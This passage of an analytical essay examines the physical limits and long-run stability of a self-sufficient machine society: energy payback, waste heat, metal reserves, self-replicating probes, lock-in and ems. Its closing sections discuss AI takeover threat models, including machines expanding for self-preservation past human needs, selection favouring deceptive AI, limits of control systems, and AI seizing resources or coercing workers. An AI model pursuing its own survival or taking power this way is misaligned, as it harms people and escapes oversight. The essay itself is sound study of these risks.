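- **Perovskite tandem cells** stack two thin light-absorbing layers, one for visible light and one for near-infrared. The best laboratory cells convert 28% of sunlight into electricity, and Binder assumes 25% for whole panels.
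- **Iron-air batteries** turn iron ore into iron to store energy and let the iron rust to release it. They would return about 55% of the energy put in. One of their catalysts has worked for only hundreds of hours in tests, and it would have to last a year.
- **Solid-state converters** raise the voltage for long-distance lines. Binder uses silicon switches, because the better material, silicon carbide, takes too long to grow.

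The system also needs many robots to install it. None of this requires new physics. Better industrial processes would save only a limited amount of energy, because the best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice the thermodynamic minimum. If every process reached its minimum, the payback time would fall from 10.4 days to 3.4.

These figures leave out the energy to build the factories. An aluminium smelting pot, for example, takes 2.6 terajoules to build, and the aluminium it produces in a year takes 62 terajoules, so the pot must run for about 16 days to process as much energy as went into building it. In an ordinary economy the pot's own energy cost is negligible, because it works for years. In an economy that doubles every two weeks, most pots are new and have made very little aluminium. Binder accounts for this with

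g(P + gK) = 1.

P is the payback time without factories, 10.4 days. K measures how much energy the factories tie up, and is 154 days² for this system. Solving the equation gives g = 0.054 a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Adding the time to process materials and build factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. Across four versions of the design, with and without batteries and long lines, it stays between about ten days and a month, even if every shipment in the supply chain takes twelve days.

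Claude guessed the factory figures, including a construction time of two to three weeks for most plants. But the result doesn't depend heavily on these guesses. If every plant took 168 days to build, like Tesla's in Shanghai, the same method would still give a doubling time of about a month. The doubling time would also be about a month, before any delays, if factories were as heavy as today's.

Doubling every month is only the limit set by energy, and a machine society might grow more slowly. Robots and chips have much longer supply chains, and Binder thinks they could be the tighter constraint. If a chip takes three months to pass through a plant, the power system could double three times before the chip is ready to help run it. Even with free energy, Binder's economy would grow at only about 1.5 a year if it used present methods for everything else.

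### Waste heat

People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is

20 × 10¹² watts / 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres = 0.04 watts per square metre.

*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) compares today's waste heat with the warming from greenhouse gases, which is far larger at 2.7 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 watts per square metre, or 92 times as much as today's waste heat. Energy use would have to double six or seven times for waste heat to have the same effect. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach that point in less than seven years, even if it emitted no carbon dioxide. Nuclear fission and fusion add waste heat just as fossil fuels do, since they all release energy that would otherwise have stayed stored.

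Balbi and Lingam estimate the warming by balancing the heat the Earth receives against the heat it radiates into space:

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1].

Q is the waste heat per square metre, S the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre), A the share of that sunlight the planet reflects (0.3), and T₀ the planet's present average temperature (288 kelvin, or 15 °C). The table applies the formula to the temperatures at which they expect serious harm and to the boiling point of water.

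| Warming | What might happen | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | Ecosystems collapse worldwide | 20 | 9 |
| 12 °C | Large areas become too hot for people and most other mammals | 42 | 10 |
| 42 °C | The planet starts losing its water | 172 | 12 |
| 85 °C | The average surface temperature reaches 100 °C | 432 | 13 |

The real limits are probably closer, because the formula leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, which traps more heat. Without feedbacks, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by only 1.1 °C, but most climate scientists expect about 3 °C. Still, each doubling of heat output adds as much heat as all the earlier ones together, so even a large error in the formula changes the number of doublings needed to reach a limit by only one or two.

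In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculate that if energy use grew by 15% a year, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. They call this the Kelvin Limit. The fuel would last much longer, because they estimate that the deuterium in the oceans could supply fusion plants with 25 billion times the energy people now use in a year.

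The 67-year figure is misleading in two ways. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the paper, notes that the Earth would become uninhabitable long before its surface boiled. But Nachtrieb and Smith also apply the 15% growth rate of data centres to all the world's energy use. Data centres growing at that rate would take about 40 years just to reach today's total. For a machine society, the number of doublings is more useful than either date.

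*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that fundamental physical limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy of computation, are very unlikely to block explosive growth this century because the economy is so far from them. Waste heat is a much closer limit, but it would still leave room for energy use to double nine times, to about 500 times its current level. Heat would therefore eventually stop an industrial explosion on Earth, but it would not prevent one from starting.

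### Why solar power is different

The Earth absorbs most of the sunlight that reaches it. A solar panel turns some of that energy into electricity, which becomes heat when a machine uses it. If the panel reflects as much light as the ground did, the planet gains no extra heat. Zhu and Zhu (2026) conclude in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, an essay on AI and thermodynamics, that solar power is thermally safe because it only redirects heat that was already there.

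Solar panels can still add heat, because they are usually darker than the land beneath them. Suppose bare ground reflects 30% of the sunlight and a panel reflects 10%. With average sunlight of 200 watts per square metre, the ground would absorb 140 watts and the panel absorbs 180. Binder's panel delivers 40 watts of electricity from the same square metre, so the extra heat equals the electricity supplied. A fusion plant supplying the same electricity would add roughly as much heat, ignoring the plant's own waste heat. If the ground reflects only 15%, the panel adds just 10 watts of heat.

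Balbi and Lingam's own formula gives solar power a clear advantage. For perfectly black panels on a planet that reflects 30% of its sunlight, the extra heat is only 30% of the power produced. But they assume that the panels convert all the light they absorb into useful power, and call the result a lower bound on the heat. Real panels turn most of that light into heat, so dark panels must cover more land to produce the same electricity. More efficient panels would reduce the warming, as would putting them on dark ground or making other surfaces more reflective.

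Solar power is also limited by space. At 40 watts per square metre, panels covering all the land on Earth would produce about 6,000 terawatts. That is 300 times present energy use, or a little over eight doublings. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, put the limit for solar power on Earth at about 3,000 times present energy use. Reaching that limit would take much more efficient panels, and probably panels on the oceans too, but would allow only three or four more doublings.

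### Running short of metals

Binder also compared the materials in his power system with the world's known deposits. Reserves are deposits that companies could profitably mine today, while resources also include deposits that may become worth mining later. Figures in the table are in millions of tons.

| Element | Needed for 100 terawatts | Needed for 1 petawatt | Reserves | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
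| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | at most 0.19 | not given |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 6.3 | at least 90,000 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 6 | not given |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 140 | at least 350 |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 980 | 1,500 |
| Iron | 2,750 | 27,500 | 87,000 | at least 260,000 |

At 100 terawatts, about five times present energy use, the system would need more caesium and iodine than known reserves contain. Iodine is plentiful in seawater, though more expensive to extract. Caesium may be harder to find, but other perovskite designs should work without it.

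At 1 petawatt, the system would also need more tin and nickel than there is in reserves, and 90% of copper reserves. Binder writes that copper would become a constraint only after panels covered most of the land. By his figures, copper seems likely to run short sooner, because all known resources would be enough for only 1.7 petawatts, with panels on 28% of the land. Robots, motors and factories would need copper too.

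If reserves ran out, construction would continue with poorer ore, which takes more energy to process. Miners already dig up about 200 tons of rock for each ton of copper, and most of the energy goes into crushing it. If ore contained half as much copper, they would crush twice as much rock. But the power system contains less than a gram of copper for each watt it delivers, so even if copper took ten times as much energy to produce, the payback time would rise only from 10.4 to about 14 days. The society would also need many more mines and crushers, which would slow it further.

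Substituting other materials can also help. Binder's long-distance lines already use aluminium instead of copper, and sodium conducts electricity well for the energy it takes to produce, though it reacts violently with water. Some substitutes make machines heavier, which increases energy use elsewhere.

Recycling can supply little of the material a fast-growing society needs, because most of its machines are too new to scrap. If solar panels last a year and their number doubles every year, old panels can supply at most half the material for new ones, or less than 2% if the number doubles every two months.

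A society that has stopped growing could get nearly all its metal from scrap. The lifetime of its machines would then matter a great deal. Suppose it has built a 1-petawatt system with 884 million tons of copper and has 616 million tons left in the ground. The table shows how long the remaining copper would last if the society used it only to replace what is lost in recycling.

| Copper recovered from scrap | Equipment lasts 1 year | Equipment lasts 25 years |
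|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 years | 350 years |
| 99% | 70 years | 1,700 years |

The short-lived design that is best for growth is therefore bad for long-term survival. A machine society would have to switch to durable equipment before its best ores ran out. The lost copper would still be on Earth, in slag heaps and landfills, so the society could recover more of it if it had energy to spare.

### Growing in thought instead

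A machine society could keep increasing the amount of thinking it does after its energy use had levelled off. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. This is Landauer's limit. At room temperature it is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which allows roughly 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule.

Davidson and colleagues assume that a simple arithmetic operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, so a perfect conventional computer could do 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. They estimate that today's chips do about 10¹³. Chips could therefore become about three million times as efficient, which would allow computation to double 21 times without using more energy. The current kind of chip technology seems able to improve only about 200-fold, which would allow seven or eight doublings. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information,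 might go beyond Landauer's limit.

Smelting has far less room than computing to become more energy-efficient. The best aluminium plants use less than twice the minimum energy physically required, while chips use millions of times their minimum. Limits on heat and metal might hardly constrain a machine society for a long time if it mostly wanted more minds, but they would soon constrain one that wanted more factories.

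### Why power is short today

These physical limits don't explain why data centres struggle to get electricity now. They used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was about 1.7% of the 28,600 terawatt-hours the world consumed, a total given in the agency's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*.

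In its World Energy Outlook, published in November 2026, the International Energy Agency expects data centres to double their electricity use by 2030 and warns of strain on power grids (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, writes that the main bottleneck is the grid rather than AI chips. The agency counted 93 large "AI factories" with a combined planned capacity of about 50 gigawatts. Binder's panels could supply that much from 1,250 square kilometres of sunny land, less than the area of Greater London, plus some extra to cover battery losses.

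Connecting the supply to customers is much harder. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including wind and solar farms, batteries and data centres, are stuck in queues for a grid connection, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The agency thinks better grid technology and more flexible rules could connect up to 1,600 gigawatts fairly soon, so much of the delay comes from how people run the grid. The IEA's June 2026 slides, *Key questions on energy and AI*, also list gas turbines, transformers, transmission lines, memory chips and chip packaging as bottlenecks that could take years to clear.

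Machines could avoid the queues for grid connections by building their own power supply next to their factories, but the equipment shortage would be harder to avoid because someone would still have to make the transformers. Data centres now take about five years to double their electricity use, over 50 times the doubling time of Binder's slowest design. If AI starts to remove the bottlenecks, delivery times for transformers and waiting times for grid connections should fall well before the world's total energy use rises sharply.

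### Land, climate and air

People and machines would compete for the same sunny, flat land. A 100-terawatt solar system would cover about 2.5 million square kilometres, slightly more than Algeria. Deserts could provide that much, although panels add the most heat when they cover bright sand. A 1-petawatt system would cover 25 million square kilometres, a sixth of all land. Farms and pastures already take up about a third of all land, and machines that didn't eat would have no reason of their own to keep panels off it.

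Machines can also tolerate a much hotter climate. Chips often run at 60 to 90 °C, so a world 12 °C warmer would make them harder to cool but wouldn't stop them from working. The same warming would make large parts of the planet deadly for people. If the machines cared only about their own survival, they might keep expanding for several doublings after people needed them to stop.

Machines also need clean air less than people do. They can filter out dust and smoke, and poisonous gases don't harm them unless they cause corrosion. Many would last longer without oxygen, which rusts steel and feeds fires, though iron-air batteries need it to release their energy. People would want smelters and mines to control their pollution, which would take equipment the machine society could otherwise use to grow.

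Fossil fuels could cause the earliest problems. The International Energy Agency forecasts that CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030, with AI as the main cause (Kitson, 2026). With current technology, Binder's economy could double in about seven months on today's energy mix, but would need 17 months on solar power alone. Companies, countries or machines racing to expand would therefore have a strong reason to burn fossil fuels first and switch to solar power later, exposing people to smoke and warming.

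## Expansion into space and stability over many generations

A machine society that reached the limits of heat and metal on Earth could keep growing in space. Davidson and colleagues estimate that capturing all the Sun's output would provide about a billion times as much energy as solar power on Earth could. That allows only about 30 more doublings, or 30 years of growth for a society that doubles every year. Beyond the solar system, growth can't stay exponential, because nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space that machines can reach in time t grows no faster than t³.

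A society that survived for thousands of years would therefore spend nearly all of that time growing slowly or not at all. It would need new materials when the old ones ran out, and its machines would have to keep doing what the society needed after thousands of rounds of replacement.

### Probes that copy themselves

According to Freitas and Merkle, Michael Arbib was the first to suggest in the scientific literature, in 1974, that self-replicating probes could explore the stars. Freitas's *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (1980) sketched how one might work. The design, called REPRO, enlarges a fusion-powered ship that the British Interplanetary Society had planned for a flight past Barnard's star, six light years away.

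REPRO would weigh 10.7 million tons, nearly all of it fuel, when it left orbit around Jupiter. It would accelerate for four years to 12% of the speed of light, coast for 43 years and brake for another four. On arrival it would land a 443-ton seed on a small moon of a giant planet. Over about 500 years the seed would grow into a factory, which would then build one new REPRO every 500 years. The fuel would come from the giant planet's atmosphere or from a large comet.

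Freitas offered this design only to show that the idea is plausible. Nobody had designed a ship of that size in detail, and he estimated the seed's materials from what American industry consumed in a year. The design therefore gives no evidence that 443 tons of machinery could make all its own parts. The method also has an advantage only for large searches. *Comparison of reproducing and nonreproducing starprobe strategies for galactic exploration* (1980) finds self-replicating probes superior for visiting more than 1,000 stars at distances beyond 100 light years.

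With a generation time of about 1,000 years and hops of six light years, REPRO's descendants would take roughly 18 million years to cross the galaxy. The last probe would be about 17,000 generations removed from the first. Other plans need far fewer generations. *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022) describes one that colonises the galaxy in 24 generations over about a million years, with each probe making up to 48 others. Fewer generations leave less opportunity for errors to build up or for the machines' purposes to change.

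### Tipler against Sagan and Newman

The physicist Frank Tipler argued that no other technological civilisation exists in our galaxy, because nobody has found its self-replicating probes here. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) reports that estimates of the time such probes would need to fill the galaxy range from 4 million to 300 million years. The galaxy is about 10 billion years old, so if anyone had launched them, they should have arrived long ago.

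In *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a set of letters in Physics Today from March 1982, readers attacked several steps of this argument. The astronomer Frank Drake doubted that anyone would spend the energy. He estimated that sending one probe at a tenth of the speed of light would take 10²² joules, as much energy as the United States produced in a century. Tipler replied that a probe travelling a thousand times more slowly might cost $3 billion to $30 billion, though it would need over 40,000 years to reach even the nearest star. The energy needed would matter much less to a society that had already surrounded the Sun with collectors, because the Sun gives off 10²² joules in about 26 millionths of a second.

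Carl Sagan and William Newman objected in 1983 that the probes would be too dangerous to build. They calculated that if the probes multiplied exponentially, the descendants of a single one could turn the whole mass of the galaxy into copies within 2 million years, according to *Cosmological thinking* (2010). They argued that any species intelligent enough to build the probes would realise this and refrain. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012) points out that Sagan and Newman assumed much faster copying than Tipler did. Pure exponential growth also ignores travel time, since probes in the middle would run out of material while others were still on their way. Even so, runaway copying in one solar system would be enough to ruin the builders.

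Their argument is weaker as an explanation of why nobody has seen any probes, because every civilisation would have to show the same restraint, and a single exception could fill the galaxy with probes.

Others have looked for reasons the probes would fail even if built. The physicist Gregory Benford wrote in one of the 1982 letters that cosmic rays would alter the machines and that some might come to compete with their makers. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) summarises Tipler's earlier answer to this kind of objection, which was that engineers, unlike evolution, have foresight. The machines' descriptions can be checked against master copies, which supports Tipler on that point, but checking doesn't stop tools from wearing.

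Altered probes might also start to eat normal ones. Ellery answers that predators and prey usually rise and fall in cycles without dying out.

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that every line of probes must eventually fail because, with finite resources and lifespans, the best design always lets errors accumulate. Each civilisation would therefore have only a small sphere of probes around it. Ashworth (2022), in *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered*, re-examined claims of this kind, and Ellery cites that work for a simpler rule that probes keep spreading as long as they copy themselves faster than they fail. The rule is enough if the failure rate stays constant, but in Kowald's account the rate rises with each generation. A society that cared more about lasting than about spreading could devote more resources to accuracy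 or plan for fewer generations.

### What the silence shows

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) extends Tipler's argument to the whole universe. In its model, self-spreading machines start at random in different galaxies, no earlier than 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. They expand outwards at a fixed speed and make every region they reach unavailable to new civilisations. At a tenth of the speed of light, they would have filled half the universe by now even if only one galaxy in a million had ever produced them. Near the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough.

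Kipping explains why we can't conclude from these numbers that such machines almost never get started. New observers can arise only in regions the machines haven't reached, so we would find ourselves in an empty region even if the rest of the universe were nearly full.

Another way of reasoning gives more weight to universes that contain more observers. If civilisations and spreading machines both become more common as a rate λ rises, the number of observers is proportional to λe^(−kλ), where k depends on how fast the machines spread. That number is largest when kλ = 1, at which point the machines have filled 63% of the universe. Philosophers haven't settled which way of reasoning is right.

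The lack of any sign of alien machines is poor evidence about whether machine societies can last, because we would see the same thing if there were no other civilisations, if other civilisations never built such machines, if the machines always broke down, or if the machines were still on their way.

### Taking Mercury apart

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) describe how a civilisation might reach other galaxies. They assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that machines can do any possible task. With the second assumption, they take for granted that machines can replace all human work and make all their own parts.

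The plan starts with a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate solar collectors around the Sun, made out of the planet Mercury:

1. Machines on Mercury build one square kilometre of solar panels.
2. They use a tenth of the power to throw material into space, which takes about 9 megajoules per kilogram. Processing and losses use up the rest.
3. Half the material becomes collectors, mainly thin mirrors. Making them and putting them in orbit takes five years.
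4. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, and the digging speeds up. A third of the sunlight they catch becomes useful power.

Sunlight at Mercury's distance carries about 9,000 watts per square metre. The first square kilometre of collectors turns a third of that into 3 gigawatts of power, which lifts 33 kilograms of material off Mercury each second, or about 5 million tons in five years. Half of that material makes 670 square kilometres of new collectors, at 3.9 kilograms per square metre. If the area grows 670-fold every five years, the collectors could surround the Sun after six rounds, or 30 years. Armstrong and Sandberg's simulation takes 31 years, with most of Mercury's mass leaving in the last four.

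This calculation includes the energy needed but not the machinery. Every second for those four years, the launchers would have to lift hundreds of times as much material as human industry produces in a year. If even 1% of the lifting energy became heat in the planet, the surface would have to reach over 2,000 °C to radiate it away, which is hot enough to melt rock and iron. Keeping the surface at about 700 °C would stretch the work to more than a century. Armstrong and Sandberg mention cooling only as a concern about the planet's core. A delay of a few centuries would hardly affect their argument about the age of the universe, but it matters to anyone who expects a Dyson swarm soon after the first robot factories.

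### From one star to other galaxies

The swarm then powers electromagnetic launchers that send probes directly to every galaxy within reach. Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator, the part that copies itself, and a rocket to stop the probe at its destination. The table shows what the plan needs with three kinds of rocket.

| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies in reach | Probes per galaxy | Time to collect the energy |
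|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tons | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tons | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

The fission probe needs 35 tons to stop 30 grams because of the rocket equation,

m₀ = m₁ × exp(artanh(v/c) / w).

Here m₀ is the probe's mass before braking, m₁ is its mass after braking, v is the speed it must lose, and w is the effective exhaust speed as a fraction of the speed of light, about 0.04 for fission. If w were a quarter lower, the probe would have to be 100 times as heavy.

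The plan is just as sensitive to the assumed amount of dust. At 99% of the speed of light, a speck of about a billionth of a gram could destroy a probe, so the plan is to send 40 to make sure that one arrives. Ten times as much dust would require hundreds of trillions of probes. Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest points of their design.

The replicator's size seems at least as doubtful. The 30-gram figure is based on a comparison with an acorn, which can weigh one gram and still grow into a tree that makes more acorns. But the replicator would have to build a chip industry on an asteroid, which is a much harder task. With a 500-ton replicator, close in mass to Freitas's seed, collecting the energy would take between 900 and 11,400 years. That is still short compared with journeys lasting up to billions of years. A society that could build a Dyson swarm and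 a replicator of either size would probably have enough energy and material to survive for as long as stars shine, so the greater threats to it would come from its own machines.

### The case for drift

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson describes what might happen if colonists spread through space in short hops. Some colonists stay at each star for a long time to build a comfortable settlement, while others use whatever they find to launch the next ships as soon as possible. The second group reaches the frontier first, and its descendants launch the later ships from there. Even if most colonists started out careful, the most hurried would eventually dominate the frontier and leave used-up star systems behind them.

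Armstrong and Sandberg reply that selection takes many generations. If probes fly straight from the Sun to their final galaxies, they can reach almost every star in two or three rounds of copying, which leaves little time for selection. This argument holds for the journey, but once the machines settled, they would still replace themselves for billions of years, and selection could act on them then.

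The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument about minds in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). If minds can copy themselves, the ones that devote everything to work and copying will outnumber those that spend time on play, art or friendship. Eventually, the successful minds might lack all the qualities people value, possibly including consciousness.

How quickly this could happen depends on how different the groups are and how much room they have to grow. Suppose two groups start at the same size, and one reinvests all its output while the other consumes 1%. When the first has grown a billionfold, it is only 23% larger than the second. If the second consumes half its output instead, the first ends up about 30,000 times larger. An industrial explosion would therefore leave a group far behind only if it consumed a much larger share of its output than its rivals did.

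Small differences in copying rate matter later, when new machines only replace old ones. A variant that leaves 1% more copies than its rivals in each ten-year generation needs about 14,000 years to go from one machine in a million to half of them, so a society could last for centuries before it noticed the change.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection among machines will start on Earth, with commercial AI systems. Natural selection needs variation, a way to pass traits on, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems have all three, since developers make many versions, reuse what worked and drop what didn't sell. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to favour systems that gain influence and deceive when that helps them. People would do the selecting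 at first, so they could also select for honesty if they were able to recognise it.

The philosopher Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of AI safety research, make a broader claim that they call substrate-needs convergence. They argue that self-sufficient machinery consists of countless parts that vary and affect their surroundings, and that any variant whose effects help it persist will become more common, whether or not a machine intends this. Electronics and the factories that make them work best in conditions that are bad for living things, so Landry and Ellen expect the machinery to reshape the planet to suit itself over time. They argue that no control system could prevent this, because any such system can detect and correct only a small part of what the machinery does.

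Landry and Ellen are probably right that no controller could track every effect. Checksums can preserve a file, but they can't show what a learning machine will become after years of work, or what its factory leaks into the soil. However, a controller only has to correct the harmful changes faster than they grow. A human body holds trillions of dividing cells and usually suppresses cancer for decades without monitoring every molecule. Landry and Ellen give no rate for the process they describe, so their argument doesn't establish whether it would take ten years or ten million.

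### The case for stability

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). Lock-in means that a set of values or institutions becomes stable enough to last a very long time. They think an institution run by AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Human institutions drift because people die, forget, change their minds and reinterpret old texts. An institution run by AI could avoid all of these by storing a complete AI mind, with error correction, in many places. Whenever a question of interpretation came up, it could start a fresh copy to answer it, then shut that copy down before experience could change it.

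Using error correction to keep a society's values stable over many generations requires AI that holds the values its designers intended, which present training methods can't guarantee. If the designers made a mistake, error correction would preserve it. The society would also have to keep learning, because new shortages would require new technology. It could store its knowledge separately from its values and update only the knowledge, but the line between them isn't always clear, because new knowledge can change what an old instruction means in practice.

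The institution also needs enough power to stop its rivals. Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top that can prevent threats to its own rule and control the main features of its territory. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a single AI. It could tax or forbid fast copying so that minds with other interests didn't lose out.

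Distance makes this harder, because an order takes tens of thousands of years to cross the galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a dominant group would first send "police probes" everywhere, with fixed instructions to stop anyone from settling without permission. The probes wouldn't need orders from home if each carried an identical copy of the authority. Human empires couldn't do this, because a distant governor was always a different person from the ruler.

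The two sides differ on four premises.

| Premise | Favours drift | Favours stability |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Machines learn on the job and keep the changes | Machines regularly go back to a checked original |
| Heredity | New machines inherit whatever their makers have become | New machines inherit only approved designs |
| Competition | Groups that copy faster get more materials and computing | Fast copying earns no advantage |
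| Central authority | There is none, or it can't see what distant machines do | One authority can inspect and overrule every group |

Accurate copying alone would not prevent selection for the fastest copiers. If a society starts with a hundred rival designs, perfect copying stops new ones from arising but lets selection choose very efficiently among those hundred. In a society with copying errors but no competition, designs would change mostly at random, with no tendency to favour the fastest copiers. Competition is therefore the most important premise, and whether it continues depends largely on whether an authority can stop it. That will depend on who controls the first self-sufficient industry, and on whether that is one group or several.

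### The Age of Em

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most detailed account of a society of copyable minds. An em is a computer emulation of a particular person's brain, made by scanning the brain and modeling its cells. It thinks and feels much as that person did. Hanson applies ordinary economics and social science to a world in which ems do almost all the work.

If an employer can copy a good worker at will, the wage falls until it barely covers the cost of running one more copy. For AI, that cost could be very low. By Binder's figures, a server that lasts five years does the equivalent of an hour of human work for about 33 cents, plus electricity. Hanson expects ems (emulated human brains) to work most of the time and own little. People can't compete at such wages, so they live on investments if they have any.

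Employers copy only the best workers, so most ems descend from fewer than about a thousand people. All the copies of one person form a clan. Because its members know each other so well, the clan can lend them money, give them advice and take responsibility for their debts. A busy em can make a short-lived copy that does one task and then ends or retires. Typical ems run about a thousand times as fast as a human brain, so long-distance conversations would seem unbearably slow to them, and they crowd into a few dense, well-cooled cities.

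Hanson thinks that minds become less flexible with experience, so an em has to retire after perhaps a century or two of subjective time, and a fresh copy from a younger backup takes over. Engineers can copy an em easily but can't redesign it much, because nobody understands the brain's code. This slows drift, because selection acts strongly at the beginning, when employers decide whom to copy, and then has little new variation to work on. The clans still compete, so em society isn't a singleton.

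The book is a weak guide to the long run. Hanson expects the economy to double roughly every month and the whole era to last only a year or two of calendar time before something else replaces it. He also assumed that emulations would arrive before any other AI that could do most human jobs, but the AI agents now at work were produced by training. His reasoning about wages applies to any worker that employers can copy cheaply. His claims about retirement, loyalty and love depend on human brains and may not apply to trained AI at all. Clans could matter even more than he expected, since millions of copies of a single AI model can already work at once.

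### How a machine society could collapse

War could end a machine society without destroying most of its machines. A closed economy might have only a few chip plants, and perhaps one plant that makes the lithography machines for all of them. If an enemy destroyed that plant, the remaining machines would keep running only until the spare chips were gone. Both sides might attack the same few sites, and each would have reason to strike early.

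Settling other stars would spread the risk, but the launchers needed to reach them would also be weapons. A 30-gram payload at half the speed of light carries about as much energy as a 100-kiloton bomb. A Dyson swarm would be fragile. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) explains that only a limited number of belts of collectors fit around a star without crossing, and that the collectors move at widely different velocities. If a war or a breakdown stopped the collectors from being steered, they would begin to hit each other.

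A machine society could also lose knowledge without noticing. In the 2000s the United States found that it could no longer make Fogbank, a material in some of its nuclear warheads, because few records existed and most of the experts had left. The first new batches were faulty. Engineers eventually found that the new, cleaner process removed an impurity that the original makers had never known they needed. Machines can store far better records than people do, but they can't record something that none of them has noticed. A society that hadn't built a chip plant from scratch for a thousand years might discover only in an emergency that its instructions no longer worked. It could reduce this risk by regularly building a plant from the stored instructions alone.

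Shared design flaws may be the hardest danger to remove. Suppose a society has ten settlements, and each has a 1% chance of dying out in any century. If the causes are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same century is one in 10²⁰. Now suppose they all run the same software, with a 0.1% chance per century that a hidden flaw stops every copy. The society would then last about 100,000 years on average, even if it added a thousand more settlements running that software.

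Using different designs in different settlements would protect the society against such a flaw, but it would also restore the variation that selection needs. To guard against both the flaw and selection, the society would have to keep its designs different and stop any of them from outgrowing the others.

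## Whether such a society should be allowed

A machine society that could last for thousands of years would also be very hard to remove. Whoever lets the first one become self-sufficient may therefore be deciding for everyone born afterwards. People have four options:

1. Refuse, and never let machines supply everything they need.
2. Permit a machine society under human direction. Machines do all the work, but people own the industry, set its goals and can shut it down.
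3. Permit an independent society, in which machines own their industry and govern themselves.
4. Delay, by forbidding self-sufficiency for now and deciding later.

### Butler's argument for refusal

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, Butler (1863) called for the destruction of every machine in the world. He observed that machines were improving much faster than animals or plants, and that people kept giving them more power to regulate themselves. He thought people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

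Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to build, feed and repair them, but only until machines could reproduce by themselves. People were already using machines to make machines, and it was in people's interest to go further. He therefore wanted war on the machines at once, with no exceptions, and wrote that if this was impossible, people were already enslaved.

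Butler's point about dependence is a good one, though his letter is at least half a joke and following its advice today would starve most of the world. Once machines were self-sufficient, they could lose people without harming themselves. His comparison with horses is also more worrying now than it was in 1863. Binder points out that horses worked the fields and carried cavalry until engines made them surplus.

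In the modern argument about extinction, machines could wipe people out without hating them, simply because they wanted land, energy or materials that people were using and were strong enough to take them. As long as AI depends on human workers, an AI that killed everyone would also destroy itself, even if its goals were terrible. Refusing to allow a self-sustaining machine society preserves this safeguard, which works even if nobody understands what the AI wants. That seems to be the best argument for refusing, since present training methods can't guarantee an AI's goals.

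AI's dependence on people is only a partial safeguard, though. As Cotra argues, AI might take over while it still needs some people, and a few thousand coerced workers might eventually be enough.

### Losing influence without a revolt

People could also lose control without any AI rebelling. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people for two reasons: people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy, and these institutions can't function without human work and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

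Household spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Companies try to please people because people have money to spend, and most people get that money by working. If machines did all the work, wages would disappear, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

Governments also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and any of these can refuse to cooperate. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less, and are often less responsive to them. Binder expects full automation to extend this problem to states in general, because rulers who don't need taxpayers or soldiers don't have to answer to them. A robot army would also remove the chance that troops refuse to fire on a crowd.

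Kulveit and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, taxing the machines and paying everyone an income, might only move the problem, because people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. The state would have economic power over its citizens, who used to have it over the state.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between two outcomes. In the milder one, which they compare to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, people are comfortable but have little say in what happens. Those cultures can now produce and share more art than before but have little power in the states around them. In the worse outcome, machines outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

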